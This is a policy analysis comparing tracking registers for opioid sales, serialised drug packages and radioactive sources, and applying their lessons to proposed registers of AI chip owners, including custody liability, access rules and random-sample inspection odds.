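| Seller | Tablets sold to Larkspur in six months | Share of a similar pharmacy's total of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor A | 54,000 | 90% |
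| Distributor B | 54,000 | 90% |
| Distributor C | 54,000 | 90% |
| All three | 162,000 | 270% |

None of the three distributors has an obvious reason to worry. A fourth, deciding whether to accept Larkspur as a customer, looks it up and learns that it bought 162,000 tablets from three suppliers. The fourth distributor can then ask Larkspur to explain. There may be a good reason, such as a cancer clinic next door, but if there isn't, the distributor can refuse the order and report it. Distributors A, B and C could also find the problem by looking up their existing customer.

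Even without names, Distributor A can subtract its own sales from the total and work out that its rivals sold Larkspur 108,000 tablets between them. If Larkspur had only two suppliers, each could calculate exactly what the other had sold. DEA (2019) promised that the new version would give an anonymous figure for each supplier, which would reveal the size of every rival's sales even if there were three or more suppliers. The 2025 slides refer only to the number of suppliers and the quantity ordered.

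DEA officials told GAO that they too worry distributors could use more detailed data for market research or to learn about competitors' contracts with pharmacies. The tool also doesn't cover purchases by manufacturers and distributors, so one distributor can't look up another's supplies.

DEA can calculate these totals easily because it already has everyone's reports, although cryptographic methods could in principle produce them without a central database. BIS could offer chip sellers a similar service for the five countries in its monthly reports. A company that split a suspiciously large order among several sellers would then be easier to spot. But the Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality rules might limit what BIS could share.

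### Evidence on the tool's use

GAO interviewed distributors in 2019, soon after DEA had added quantities. They had several complaints:

- They could look up only one pharmacy at a time, though some distributors supply thousands.
- Each distributor had one login, so only one employee could use the tool at once.
- The total for an opioid combined all its strengths, although people abuse some strengths more than others.
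- The tool counted each warehouse as a supplier. If Distributor B had shipped from two warehouses, Larkspur would have appeared to have four suppliers.

DEA defended the last point by saying that each warehouse has its own registration. An industry association and two distributors called the tool a step in the right direction, but the association and four distributors considered it too limited. DEA later worked with the industry on the complaints, and by May 2021 GAO was satisfied that DEA had addressed them all.

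There is much less evidence that the tool reduces diversion. In 2020 GAO found that DEA had no measurable targets for the results of its data work. The tool was meant to improve suspicious-order reports. DEA had received at least 1.5 million of these since 2014, but only two of the field offices that GAO interviewed said one had been the main reason for opening a criminal investigation in the past year. Many reports didn't explain why the order was suspicious, and some distributors reported any order above a fixed limit. A distributor that had looked up Larkspur could give DEA a better reason by reporting that the pharmacy was buying nearly three times as much as its peers.

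DEA had the full figures, so it didn't need distributors to tell it this. But GAO found that DEA made little use of automated searches. DEA ran an algorithm each quarter to compare an area's drug purchases with its population, and it searched for unusually large buyers, but it didn't continuously check transactions for signs of diversion. By 2021, it had a new platform for finding outliers in opioid sales.

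Missing such patterns could cause serious harm. Between 2006 and 2012, a single pharmacy in a West Virginia town of 406 people received nearly 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, or about 12 doses a day for every resident, although some customers presumably came from elsewhere. The sales were in ARCOS, but the public learned of such cases only after newspapers obtained the data.

### How the sales data became public

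About 1,300 cities, counties, Native American tribes and other public bodies sued opioid makers, distributors and pharmacy chains over the costs of the epidemic. A federal judge in Ohio handled the cases together. The plaintiffs needed to show which companies had supplied their areas, so they subpoenaed the DEA for the ARCOS data.

The DEA offered two years of data instead of the nine the plaintiffs wanted, with numbers in place of company names and only the first three digits of postal codes. The judge eventually ordered the agency to produce the data for the whole country from 2006 to 2014, for use only in the lawsuits and in law enforcement. The plaintiffs used the data to find companies they hadn't known to sue and to drop others they had named by mistake, according to the Sixth Circuit's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019).

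The Washington Post and HD Media, which owns the Charleston Gazette-Mail in West Virginia, then asked three of the counties for their copies under state public-records laws. DEA objected that its investigations often last for years, so even ten-year-old sales could matter to an open case. The companies objected that the data were confidential business information and could help their competitors. The judge agreed with DEA and the companies, and the newspapers appealed.

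In June 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the newspapers by two votes to one. The majority held that DEA and the companies had to show a specific harm and had not done so. The data were at least four years old, and prosecutors generally have only five years to bring charges for drug offences. The judges also thought that old sales figures would be of little use to competitors.

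HD Media had already reported on some ARCOS data, which it obtained from West Virginia's attorney general in 2016. The data showed sales to every retail pharmacy in the state from 2007 to 2012. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and helped prompt a congressional investigation, and neither DEA nor the companies could point to any damage from it. The companies replied that DEA already published totals by broad postal area. Those totals were in grams and didn't identify pharmacies, so reporters couldn't have used them to find the one in the town of 406 people.

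The court was less convincing on another of DEA's arguments. The court had suggested that DEA could remove entries connected to open investigations and release the rest. DEA's lawyer said a manufacturer would notice that its data were missing and guess that it was under investigation. The majority replied that the manufacturer already had its own sales figures. That is true, but the manufacturer would still learn about the investigation. DEA could reduce that risk by also removing some unrelated companies' entries, or by waiting until the investigation was over.

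Judge Ralph Guy, who dissented, thought the plaintiffs were entitled to the data for their lawsuits but the newspapers were not. The newspapers could have asked DEA for the data under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and a court could revisit the question after a trial. Guy also cited an earlier case in which another appeals court found that DEA's evidence supported a likelihood of competitive harm from releasing ARCOS data. The Sixth Circuit's decision left open the possibility that releasing sales data causes harm, but a company in that position has to prove the harm, which becomes harder as the data age.

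The appeals court let the trial judge protect entries tied to specific investigations but prohibited another blanket ban on disclosure. The judge first lifted the secrecy order for data up to the end of 2012, according to a later order reproduced by FindLaw. The Washington Post used the data to report that companies distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012.

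Congress has given ATF's gun-trace data and BIS's reports on chip buyers stronger protection against this kind of release than ARCOS had.

### From lots to individual packages

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) in 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated drugs away from patients. It covers most prescription drugs, whether or not they are controlled substances. Unlike ARCOS, it leaves the records with the companies.

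The first stage began in 2015 and tracked drugs by lot. With each sale, the seller had to give the buyer the product's name, lot number, quantity and date of sale, and the names of both parties. Sellers also generally had to pass on a history of earlier sales, so a pharmacy could have papers showing the drug's route from the manufacturer.

The second stage uses serial-number records. Each package has a barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, according to Freyr's *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers*. The seller sends the buyer matching electronic data but no longer has to pass on the whole history, so the buyer doesn't have to learn who supplied the seller. Each company keeps the data for its own purchases and sales for at least six years. An official who wants the full chain has to assemble it from those records.

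If police find an oxycodone bottle from a lot of 6,000 bottles that went to 150 pharmacies, a trace using lot records could return all 150 names. Serial numbers could narrow the result to Larkspur, the pharmacy that received the bottle, if every company had recorded it correctly.

The trace would end at Larkspur because the DSCSA doesn't treat filling a prescription as a sale that the pharmacy must track. Pharmacists also often move tablets into a plain container for the patient, leaving the serial number on the original bottle. The DSCSA is therefore much more useful for tracing a stolen unopened bottle than for tracing loose tablets.

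FDA and other federal or state officials can request the records during a recall or an investigation of a suspect drug. The tracing rules, in section 582 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, give manufacturers and wholesale distributors one business day to reply, with a maximum of 48 hours. Pharmacies have two business days. FDA can set a different reasonable time in either case. If the manufacturer and one wholesaler each took the full 48 hours, an official would have Larkspur's name after four days.

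Companies can also check a suspicious package without seeing its sales history. A wholesaler or pharmacy can send the serial number to the manufacturer, which normally has 24 hours to say whether it assigned that number. This can expose an invented number, but a counterfeit package with a copied number might pass.

### Deadlines and failures of data exchange

The package-level rules were due to take effect on 27 November 2023, but FDA gave companies another year to get their systems working. In June 2024 it exempted small pharmacies until November 2026 and said that larger companies would get no more time, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA grants small dispensers more time but nobody else*.

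Four months later, FDA gave larger companies more time after all. According to NCPA's *FDA issues DSCSA exemption for certain dispensers with 26 or more FTEs* (2024), the new exemption covered companies that had connected their data systems with those of their immediate trading partners, or had documented their attempts to do so, but still had trouble exchanging data. The exemption had a separate end date for each part of the trade.

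| Companies | End of the general exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies and other dispensers | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies and other dispensers | 27 November 2027 |

FDA set the last date in August 2026, less than four months before the small pharmacies' previous exemption would have expired. A pharmacy qualifies if the company that owns it had no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians on 27 November 2026, so a small branch of a large chain doesn't qualify. Small pharmacies can use the exemption without telling FDA. Larger companies that still can't comply have to apply for a waiver, and FDA reports in *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* that it has received numerous requests for waivers and exemptions.

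Companies had to exchange data as well as make the barcodes. A wholesaler has to know which bottles are in each shipment and send their serial numbers in a form that the pharmacy's software can read. To do this, it first needs accurate data from the manufacturer. A company with a working system can still fail to exchange data if its supplier's or customer's system doesn't work.

Small pharmacies often lack the staff, money or equipment for this, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026). FDA surveyed them in 2026 to find out what they could do, and plans to publish its assessment and hold a public meeting before the exemption ends. If the agency enforced the rules sooner, some pharmacies might have to turn away genuine drugs because the data were missing or wrong.

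In the meantime, the exemption lets small pharmacies and, in some cases, their suppliers keep using their existing methods, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. If Larkspur is exempt, its wholesaler may have recorded only the lot number when it sold Larkspur the bottle that police found. The trace would then produce a list of the wholesaler's customers for that lot. DEA could use ARCOS to see which of them had bought unusual amounts of oxycodone, but couldn't prove which one had bought the bottle.

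## Radioactive sources: a national register of serial-numbered items

The National Source Tracking System is a central repository, like ARCOS, but it also records serial numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian radioactive material, launched it in January 2009. It covers sealed sources, which are capsules of radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to sterilise instruments, check welds and look for oil. The register lists each source's maker, model, serial number and licensed holder. A trace takes one search and, if all the reports are correct, finds the current holder.

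### Which sources the register covers

The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive material into five categories by its danger to health. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a category 3 quantity is 1 to 10 times the amount that could permanently injure someone. Category 2 is 10 to 1,000 times that amount, and category 1 is anything larger. The register covers sources in categories 1 and 2.

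The threshold depends on the material. The table's category thresholds come from NRC's *National Source Tracking System (NSTS)*, and its half-lives come from NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*. One terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion atomic decays a second.

| Material | Category 1 starts at | Category 2 starts at | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 30 TBq | 0.3 TBq | 5.27 years |
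| Caesium-137 | 100 TBq | 1 TBq | 30.1 years |
| Iridium-192 | 80 TBq | 0.8 TBq | 73.8 days |

The NRC chose the threshold with dirty bombs in mind, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. In 2003 a working group from the NRC and the Department of Energy listed the quantities it was most concerned about and recommended a national register. These quantities were close to the international thresholds for category 2, so the NRC adopted the international thresholds.

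An NRC page online in 2024 gives the total as more than 76,000 sources, held by about 1,400 licensees. About 52% were in category 1 and 48% in category 2, and most contained cobalt-60. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2*, a proposed rule of April 2026, puts the number of category 1 and category 2 quantities at about 80,000. The NRC shares responsibility for them with 40 "agreement states", which regulate certain radioactive materials within their borders.

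Sources also drop off the register's active list as they decay. An iridium source of 3.2 TBq falls to 0.8 TBq after two half-lives, or about five months. Once it drops below the threshold, the system automatically stops listing it as active but keeps its history.

### One transfer, reported twice

Suppose Sycamore Isotopes sells that iridium source to Teton Inspection, which checks pipeline welds (both companies are invented). Sycamore ships the source on Monday 7 December 2026, and it arrives on Thursday. eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires each company to report its side by the close of the next business day.

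| | Sycamore's report | Teton's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting company | Name, address, licence number and the person preparing the report | The same details for Teton |
| Other company | Teton's name, licence number and shipping address | Sycamore's name, address and licence number |
| Source | Maker, model, serial number, material, strength and the date of that strength | The same |
| Dates | Shipped 7 December; expected 10 December | Received 10 December |
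| Deadline | Tuesday 8 December | Friday 11 December |

If Teton's report does not arrive as expected, the system alerts the regulators, who can ask both companies where the source is. This check is automatic, whereas comparisons of distributors' reports are made at the request of DEA's investigators. Sycamore can't complete the transfer on the register without Teton's report. The buyer of an AI chip could confirm a sale in the same way.

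If Teton enters the serial number as 4871 instead of 4817, the register will show one source that never arrived and another that nobody sent. Teton must correct the mistake within five business days of discovering it. Each January, every licensee must also compare the sources it has with those the register lists under its name, resolve any differences and confirm that the data are correct. This check could reveal a transfer that both companies forgot to report, which the automatic alert would miss.

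Manufacturers report each new source they produce, and licensees also report when they take apart or dispose of one. According to the NRC, the rule that created the system required manufacturers to give each tracked source a unique serial number, so investigators don't face the problem that unmarked blasting caps pose. But the register leaves out capsules that a manufacturer keeps as bulk material and does not plan to distribute soon.

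### Who may see the list

The NRC designates the data "Official Use Only", a label for sensitive information that is not formally classified. Access depends on who is asking, according to the NRC:

| User | What they can see |
|---|---|
| A licensee | Its own sources |
| The NRC and each agreement state | Sources held by their own licensees |
| The Department of Energy | Sources at its own facilities |
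| Customs and border staff | Imports and exports |
| Police and homeland security agencies | Limited data, if they need it |
| Any government agency | Lost and stolen sources |
| The public | Nothing |

Teton can't look up Sycamore's other customers. To log in to Teton's own records, an employee must prove their identity, then use a PIN and a one-time password. Licensees can also mail paper reports to a help desk at Leidos, a private contractor.

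The main fear for chips and drugs is that a rival will see the customer list, but for radioactive sources it is theft. A complete list would show a thief which buildings contain caesium or cobalt and how much each one has, so the thief could choose the least protected. The information would also stay useful for much longer than drug sales figures do, because a caesium source still has about 80% of its strength after ten years.

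Secrecy does much less against insiders. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who knew where his workplace kept its iridium devices and had stolen three of them. According to a court filing, he intended to release the material at a nearby mall.

The authorities also use the list to prevent theft. The NRC can use it to decide which licensees to send a security warning or inspect earlier, and police can use it to find places that need more protection during an event. If someone finds an abandoned source, officials can search the list for its last recorded holder. The NRC's description of this search gives no success rate, so its success can't be compared with that of ATF's gun traces.

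### Undercover purchases

The register also helps to check buyers before a sale. A licence limits how much radioactive material a company may hold, so a regulator needs to know how much the buyer already has. If Teton's licence allows 10 TBq of iridium and the register shows that it has 8 TBq, another 3.2 TBq would put it over the limit. Vendors of category 1 and 2 quantities must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through the NRC's License Verification System, which draws on the register and a database of licences. NRC officials told GAO that licences are too complex for a computer to do the whole check.

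For category 3, a vendor can simply accept a copy of the licence from the buyer. GAO investigators tested this by setting up shell companies, forging a licence and sending it to two American vendors. Both vendors sold them a category 3 quantity. The investigators paid, inspected the packages on arrival and refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the vendors and their shippers. GAO photographed the packages in November 2021 and March 2022.

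The licence check failed in both cases. The register wasn't involved because it doesn't cover category 3. GAO didn't try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, so its test doesn't show whether a forger could get past the stricter check.

A third vendor asked the state regulator about the licence, though no US rule required it to. It was one of the foreign companies GAO had approached to test customs checks on imports. The state recognised the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO, and the investigators abandoned the purchase.

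GAO had run similar tests before:

| Year of report | Licence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Fraudulent | Investigators brought radioactive material into the country |
| 2007 | Genuine NRC licence, then altered | Sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Genuine licence, then altered | Sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2022 | Forged | Two vendors delivered; one foreign vendor exposed the forgery |

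PBS (2007) reported that, after the 2007 test, an NRC commissioner said the agency was introducing face-to-face meetings for all licence requests. In the next test, in 2016, an agreement-state official still accepted assurances that a fictitious company would build secure storage and hire qualified staff once it had its licence, according to Exchange Monitor.

After the later tests, NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve a proposed rule that would require vendors to check category 3 licences through the verification system or with the authority that issued them (Dorman, 2022, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*). In March 2024 the Commission said it was "unable to reach a decision" (NRC, 2024), and the draft rule went no further.

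By March 2026, the NRC had carried out neither of GAO's 2022 recommendations. It had also postponed work on features that would make licences harder to forge, including QR codes, which will help only if vendors scan them. It planned to resume testing these features between July and September 2026 and to finish by the end of March 2027.

### What the register cannot detect

The register records the transfers that licensees declare. The sources don't transmit their locations. The register doesn't track shipments in real time, as the NRC acknowledged when it launched the system.

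Many lawful movements also need no report. Teton can move a source between two sites on the same licence, or take it to most temporary job sites, without updating the register, so police who want to know the source's current location have to ask Teton.

If someone steals the source, the register will still list it under Teton's name until Teton notices and reports the loss. Licensees must currently check at least once a week that their category 2 material is still there. The NRC has proposed ending this requirement, arguing that many of these sources are in daily use and that licensees must still monitor for unauthorised access. A timeline of NRC rules lists the final rule for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

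The NRC's argument works well for a device that Teton takes to a job every morning, but it is less convincing for a spare that sits in storage for months. An employee with permission to enter the storage area might not set off an alarm, and the NRC says it introduced the weekly check partly because of insiders. Without that check, nobody might miss the spare until Teton's next physical inventory.

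Two-sided reporting can't detect a dishonest recipient either. The Bangkok company in the New York chip case allegedly sent its servers on to China, but it could first have truthfully confirmed that they had arrived. A licensee could likewise confirm a delivery and secretly hand over the source the next day. The register would still list the licensee as the holder, even though someone else had the source.

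### Whether to track smaller sources

In 2008 the NRC proposed extending the register to smaller sources. The following year its staff recommended a final rule covering category 3 sources, but the commissioners split two to two. GAO recommended the same extension in 2016. A 2021 report from the National Academies also called for tracking category 3 sources, according to Homeland Security Today's *Use of Radioactive Materials in Commercial Applications Has Increased by 30 Percent*.

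One argument for the extension is that small purchases can add up. Two cobalt sources of 0.2 TBq each are in category 3, but together they exceed the category 2 threshold of 0.3 TBq. Neither would appear on the register, because the threshold applies to each source separately.

The NRC and GAO also disagree about which harms to count. The NRC looks mainly at prompt deaths and direct health effects from radiation, as it told The Washington Times (2024). By that measure, a dirty bomb with a category 3 source would probably do limited damage. GAO also counts the cost of cleaning up and abandoning contaminated areas, and deaths during a chaotic evacuation. In an interview for Federal News Network's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is urged to improve its dirty bombs policy* (2024), GAO director Allison Bawden cited the harm from evacuations after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

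GAO reports that a 2019 accident at the University of Washington involving about one curie of caesium-137 led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. Category 3 starts at about 2.7 curies for caesium-137, so the source was well below even the proposed limit. Tracking wouldn't have prevented the accident, but the cost suggests that the NRC's measure leaves out a large part of the harm.

The argument against new rules is that they would cost more than they are worth. In *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*, Commissioner Wright voted against stricter licence checks for category 3 sources, citing the staff's cost-benefit analysis, while Commissioner Crowell supported them because of the weaknesses GAO had found. Tracking every category 3 source would presumably cost more than checking licences, since licensees would have to report each transfer and count their stock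 every January.

The reports themselves cost little to file. The NRC estimates, in a notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *Government Asks* (2025), that 977 respondents file 17,825 reports a year and spend 2,181 hours on them, or about seven minutes per report. If the extension produced ten times as many reports, they would take about 22,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.2 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

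This leaves out the cost of training new users, inspecting more companies and correcting more errors. Some of the work would fall on the states. In 2022, 30 of the 39 agreement states did not put their category 3 licences in the national licence database, so their regulators would have to enter the licences or answer vendors' calls.

The case for checking category 3 licences is stronger than for tracking the sources. A phone call before the sale could have stopped both of GAO's purchases. With tracking alone, the vendors would have had until the business day after shipping to report the sales, so any alert about the false licence could have come too late. Tracking would still help regulators notice a buyer accumulating small sources, and help police identify the owner of a source they found. It would also lengthen the list of locations to protect, although a thief who obtained the list would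 probably start with the stronger sources already on it.

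## Proposals for a register of AI chip owners

Since 2023, researchers have proposed registers that would list the owner of each advanced AI chip, much as the NRC's register lists the holder of each large radioactive source. Such a register would go well beyond BIS's monthly reports. The proposals are largely alike in what each entry should contain, and differ mainly in who should keep the register and who may read it.

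### Who would hold the data

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. Chips would record traces of the training they did, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. To draw a fair sample, the inspectors would need to know which chips exist and who has them. Shavit therefore proposed that an international consortium of governments keep a directory of chip owners. The consortium would be similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections for its members.

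CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes a register for the narrower purpose of letting BIS know where each exported chip is supposed to be. BIS would collect the data through a type of export licence that it would normally grant. The plan needs no treaty, but it leaves out chips that stay in the United States and gives other governments no automatic right to see the data.

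In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an international register. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, which auditors could use to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Sastry and colleagues didn't settle who would run the register. In *OHGOOD*, Jones (2024) proposed an international non-profit body called the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database and described its procedures step by step.

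Later proposals mostly have public authorities run the register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with a register run by a group of allied states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has owners register their chips with a central regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a new international body whose database would also record the declared use of each chip.

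| Proposal | Who keeps the register | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | International consortium of governments | Specialised data-centre chips |
| CNAS (2023) | BIS | Exported chips under US controls |
| Sastry and colleagues | Not settled | New cutting-edge AI chips |
| *OHGOOD* | International non-profit | Chips that could play a large part in training a high-risk model |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Group of allied states | State-of-the-art chips, from factory to destruction |
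| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Central regulator | AI chips and their locations |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | New international body | Chips above a computing threshold, with their declared uses |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also mentions the option of recording serial numbers on a blockchain, a ledger copied among many parties so that none of them can secretly rewrite it. This protects existing entries from tampering but does not ensure that they were accurate when recorded.

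Most of these designs are central repositories, so one leak could expose every buyer. In the nuclear system, by contrast, Jones notes that states keep their own registers of nuclear material and share the data with the IAEA. If chip registers worked this way, a leak from one country would expose only that country's buyers, but two registers would have to match on every cross-border sale.

### From the factory to the first owner

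Shavit would start tracking chips before they are finished. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the processes suited to AI chips. Inspectors could count their output, for example by filming key machines continuously. The wafers then go to a larger number of firms for cutting and packaging, and each would have to account for what it received and passed on.

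Comparing the register with the factory count tests whether the register is complete. Suppose factories have produced 5 million working chips, and the register lists 4.9 million with owners and 60,000 as destroyed. The other 40,000 are missing, and the custody records should show who had them last.

Each chip also needs an identifier, which its maker sends to the register. Jones wants identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. One way is to give each chip a secret key, as location verification does. A separate component that stores such a key costs less than a dollar, compared with $40,000 or more for an AI chip, but it would have to be built into the chip's own silicon so that nobody could swap it. Convergence Analysis, a group that evaluated a possible US register in 2024, thought such hardware features would be hard to add and that people could probably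 bypass them. Jones would start with ordinary serial numbers instead of waiting for better identifiers.

Suppose that the 512 chips Pecan Components sells to Johor Compute are on a register like OHGOOD's. Pecan reports the sale, and Johor Compute confirms it. The buyer's confirmation is essential because Pecan could otherwise claim to have sold chips that it had kept or sent elsewhere. Both companies would have to update the register promptly, perhaps within seven days.

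Johor Compute could also prove that it has the chips by installing them and having each one sign a message with its key. Jones doesn't expect this of resellers like Pecan, which may never take the chips out of their boxes.

Each company would have its identity checked once, when it opened an account, rather than at every sale. It would also have to name its real owners. Johor Compute, for example, would name its American parent, Alamo Data. A front company could still lie, but it would have to do so before it could be registered as a buyer.

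Fist and Grunewald later drafted a simpler rule, published in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Only the previous owner would report. For each item, it would give BIS the serial number, the product name, the new owner, the operator of the new location and the transfer dates, and say whether the item was lost. The report would be due by the end of the following month.

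The draft covers changes of ownership or location abroad, but only if they involve more than 100 items in three months. Johor Compute would have to report reselling 128 chips at once, but not reselling 64 in each of two separate quarters.

### Rental, resale and loss

A list of owners would miss many of the parties regulators care about, because most leading AI developers rent their chips. Jones would treat a rental as a temporary transfer. If Johor Compute rented 256 chips to a laboratory for three months, the register would still list Johor Compute as the owner but also name the laboratory and the end date. The draft rule in CNAS's 2025 paper excludes loans and leases, so BIS would learn nothing about the laboratory.

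Short rentals are harder to record. If Johor Compute rented every chip to a different customer each hour, it would generate about 4.5 million entries a year. Jones suggests letting the cloud provider update customers' records automatically and keeping fewer details about low-risk rentals. Customers' names would still be only as reliable as the provider's identity checks.

Jones would stop tracking a chip once it passes to someone who poses little risk, such as a person buying a graphics card to play games. That decision would depend on the type of chip, the number bought and facts about the buyer, such as an unusual method of payment. The last entry would keep the shop's order number, so if the chip later turned up at a company training a high-risk model, investigators could ask the shop who had bought it. A large buyer that acquired chips from small owners would have to put those chips back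 on the register.

Owners would also report chips that were lost, destroyed or stolen. Jones expects few large losses, because the chips are expensive and companies usually sell their old ones. But a dishonest owner could report 128 chips as scrapped and then sell them, so the register would need some proof of destruction. Chips could drop off the register as they become obsolete, much as radioactive sources do when they decay.

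### Who answers for a missing chip

Under Shavit's plan, the most recent holder is responsible if wafers or unfinished chips go missing. The same principle would work for finished chips if combined with Jones's rule that the buyer must confirm a sale. The last registered holder would have to account for a missing chip, and that duty would pass to the buyer only when the buyer confirmed receipt.

If Pecan ships 512 chips and Johor Compute confirms only 500, Pecan has to account for the other 12. It might show that the carrier lost a box or that Johor Compute miscounted. This gives Pecan a reason to press for confirmation and to avoid customers who might not give it. Once Johor Compute confirms all 512, it has to account for them instead. If it secretly sells 128 and an inspector asks to see one of those, it can't shift responsibility to the buyer, because the buyer never confirmed the purchase.

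The rule determines which company must explain a missing chip first, but it doesn't establish that the company is guilty. A victim of theft can report the loss, preferably before being asked about the chip. Under CNAS's 2023 plan, an owner that failed to present a chip could face an investigation, a site visit or a temporary ban on further purchases. BIS could also investigate earlier owners.

That last power matters because the last recorded holder may be a shell company, which could confirm a purchase, send the chips abroad and shut down. If the duty to explain ended with that company, the seller would have little reason to look closely at its customers. But if sellers remained liable for every chip they sold, they might refuse honest customers they didn't know well. A reasonable compromise would be to hold earlier owners responsible if they ignored clear warning signs.

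A refundable deposit could give owners another reason to keep their entries accurate. Jones suggests perhaps 5% of a chip's price, which the register would repay to the current owner over five years. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. In one reported smuggling deal, a Chinese customer ordered servers containing 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Smugglers working at those prices would probably accept losing the deposit.

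The deposit could be more useful as a warning, because an unclaimed payment would prompt regulators to ask where the chip was. This would work only if owners had to show that they still had the chip before they were paid.

### Who may look at the register

Jones sets out four levels of access:

- Each state sees only the chips in its own territory.
- All states that have joined a treaty see every entry.
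- Vetted outsiders can apply to see selected data for an approved purpose.
- Everyone can see everything.

He would start from full publication, which he thinks would make chips harder to hide, help researchers and build public trust. He points out that lists of internet addresses are public even where they reveal military equipment, and that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors.

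Publishing the register would help outsiders. The Bloomberg reporters who had the serial number of a rack in Shanghai could have looked up its last purchaser instead of asking Gigabyte. A public register would also let a company notice that a smuggler had registered chips in its name, though the company would only need to see its own entries for that.

A public register would reduce commercial secrecy more for small chip owners than for large ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) already estimates how many leading chips the largest American cloud companies own, so publishing their totals would reveal relatively little. But Epoch AI bases its figures on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, while a register would give competitors exact quantities within days of each purchase. It would also expose smaller companies for which no good estimates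 exist.

Delaying disclosure would help less than it did with opioid sales, because a chip can stay in service for years and an old entry may still show how much computing power a company has.

The register could also expose state secrets, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to see which company or ministry was gathering enough chips for a large project. Jones accepts that thieves might combine sales records with public data on ships and aircraft to find chips in transit, and that governments would hesitate to reveal secure sites. He suggests delaying publication, removing sensitive details or publishing only totals.

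The comparison with reactors is weak on this point because nobody can carry off a reactor or easily hide one. Radioactive sources are more like chips, and the NRC does not publish any of its register of them.

Openness could also affect rivalry between states. Jones worries that a government might rush to catch up if it saw that a rival had many more chips. But secrecy can have the same effect. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for an American build-up.

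The case for publishing every entry is weak. Publishing totals by country, and perhaps by large owner, would give the public much of the benefit while revealing far less about individual purchases. Inspectors need the individual entries, but they could get them under the first or second level of access. Even the second level would require rival states to show each other their holdings, which is one reason for interest in encrypted registers that allow only limited queries.

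### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can test a register without examining every chip. Let *f* be the share of entries that are false and *n* the number of entries that inspectors check. A single random check misses the false entries with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

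If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This holds whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, because the result depends on the share of false entries. A small fraud in a large register is much harder to find:

| False entries among 1 million | Share | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% |
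| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% |

Fist and Grunewald used the same formula to calculate how many checks BIS would need to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips. They chose that number because it is roughly enough for a large AI computing cluster, and smaller losses would matter less. With 1 million exported chips, BIS would need 229 checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year. With 10 million exported chips, the 10,000 would be only 0.1% of the total, and BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year.

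Under the plan, BIS would pick chips every two weeks and tell their owners to mail them to one of 30 American trade offices around the world. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from China in time. Staff would check the chip's identifier, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two.

The formula applies only if every entry has the same chance of selection, independently of the others. Inspectors could save money by visiting three data centres and checking 100 chips at each, but that is not equivalent to 300 independent checks. If the data centres are of equal size and all the false entries belong to 1% of them, inspectors who visit three have only about a 3% chance of choosing one with false entries.

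The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If replicas and borrowed chips fool the inspectors half the time, the chance of detection in the 1% example falls from 95% to 78%. Inspectors can also sample only chips that are on the register, so finding chips that were never registered requires the factory count.

A failed check doesn't show how large the problem is. In the 1% example, inspectors would find an average of three false entries in 300 checks, and some of them could be typing errors or unreported moves between buildings. Inspectors would have to look at the owner's other chips to tell a mistake from a smuggling operation.

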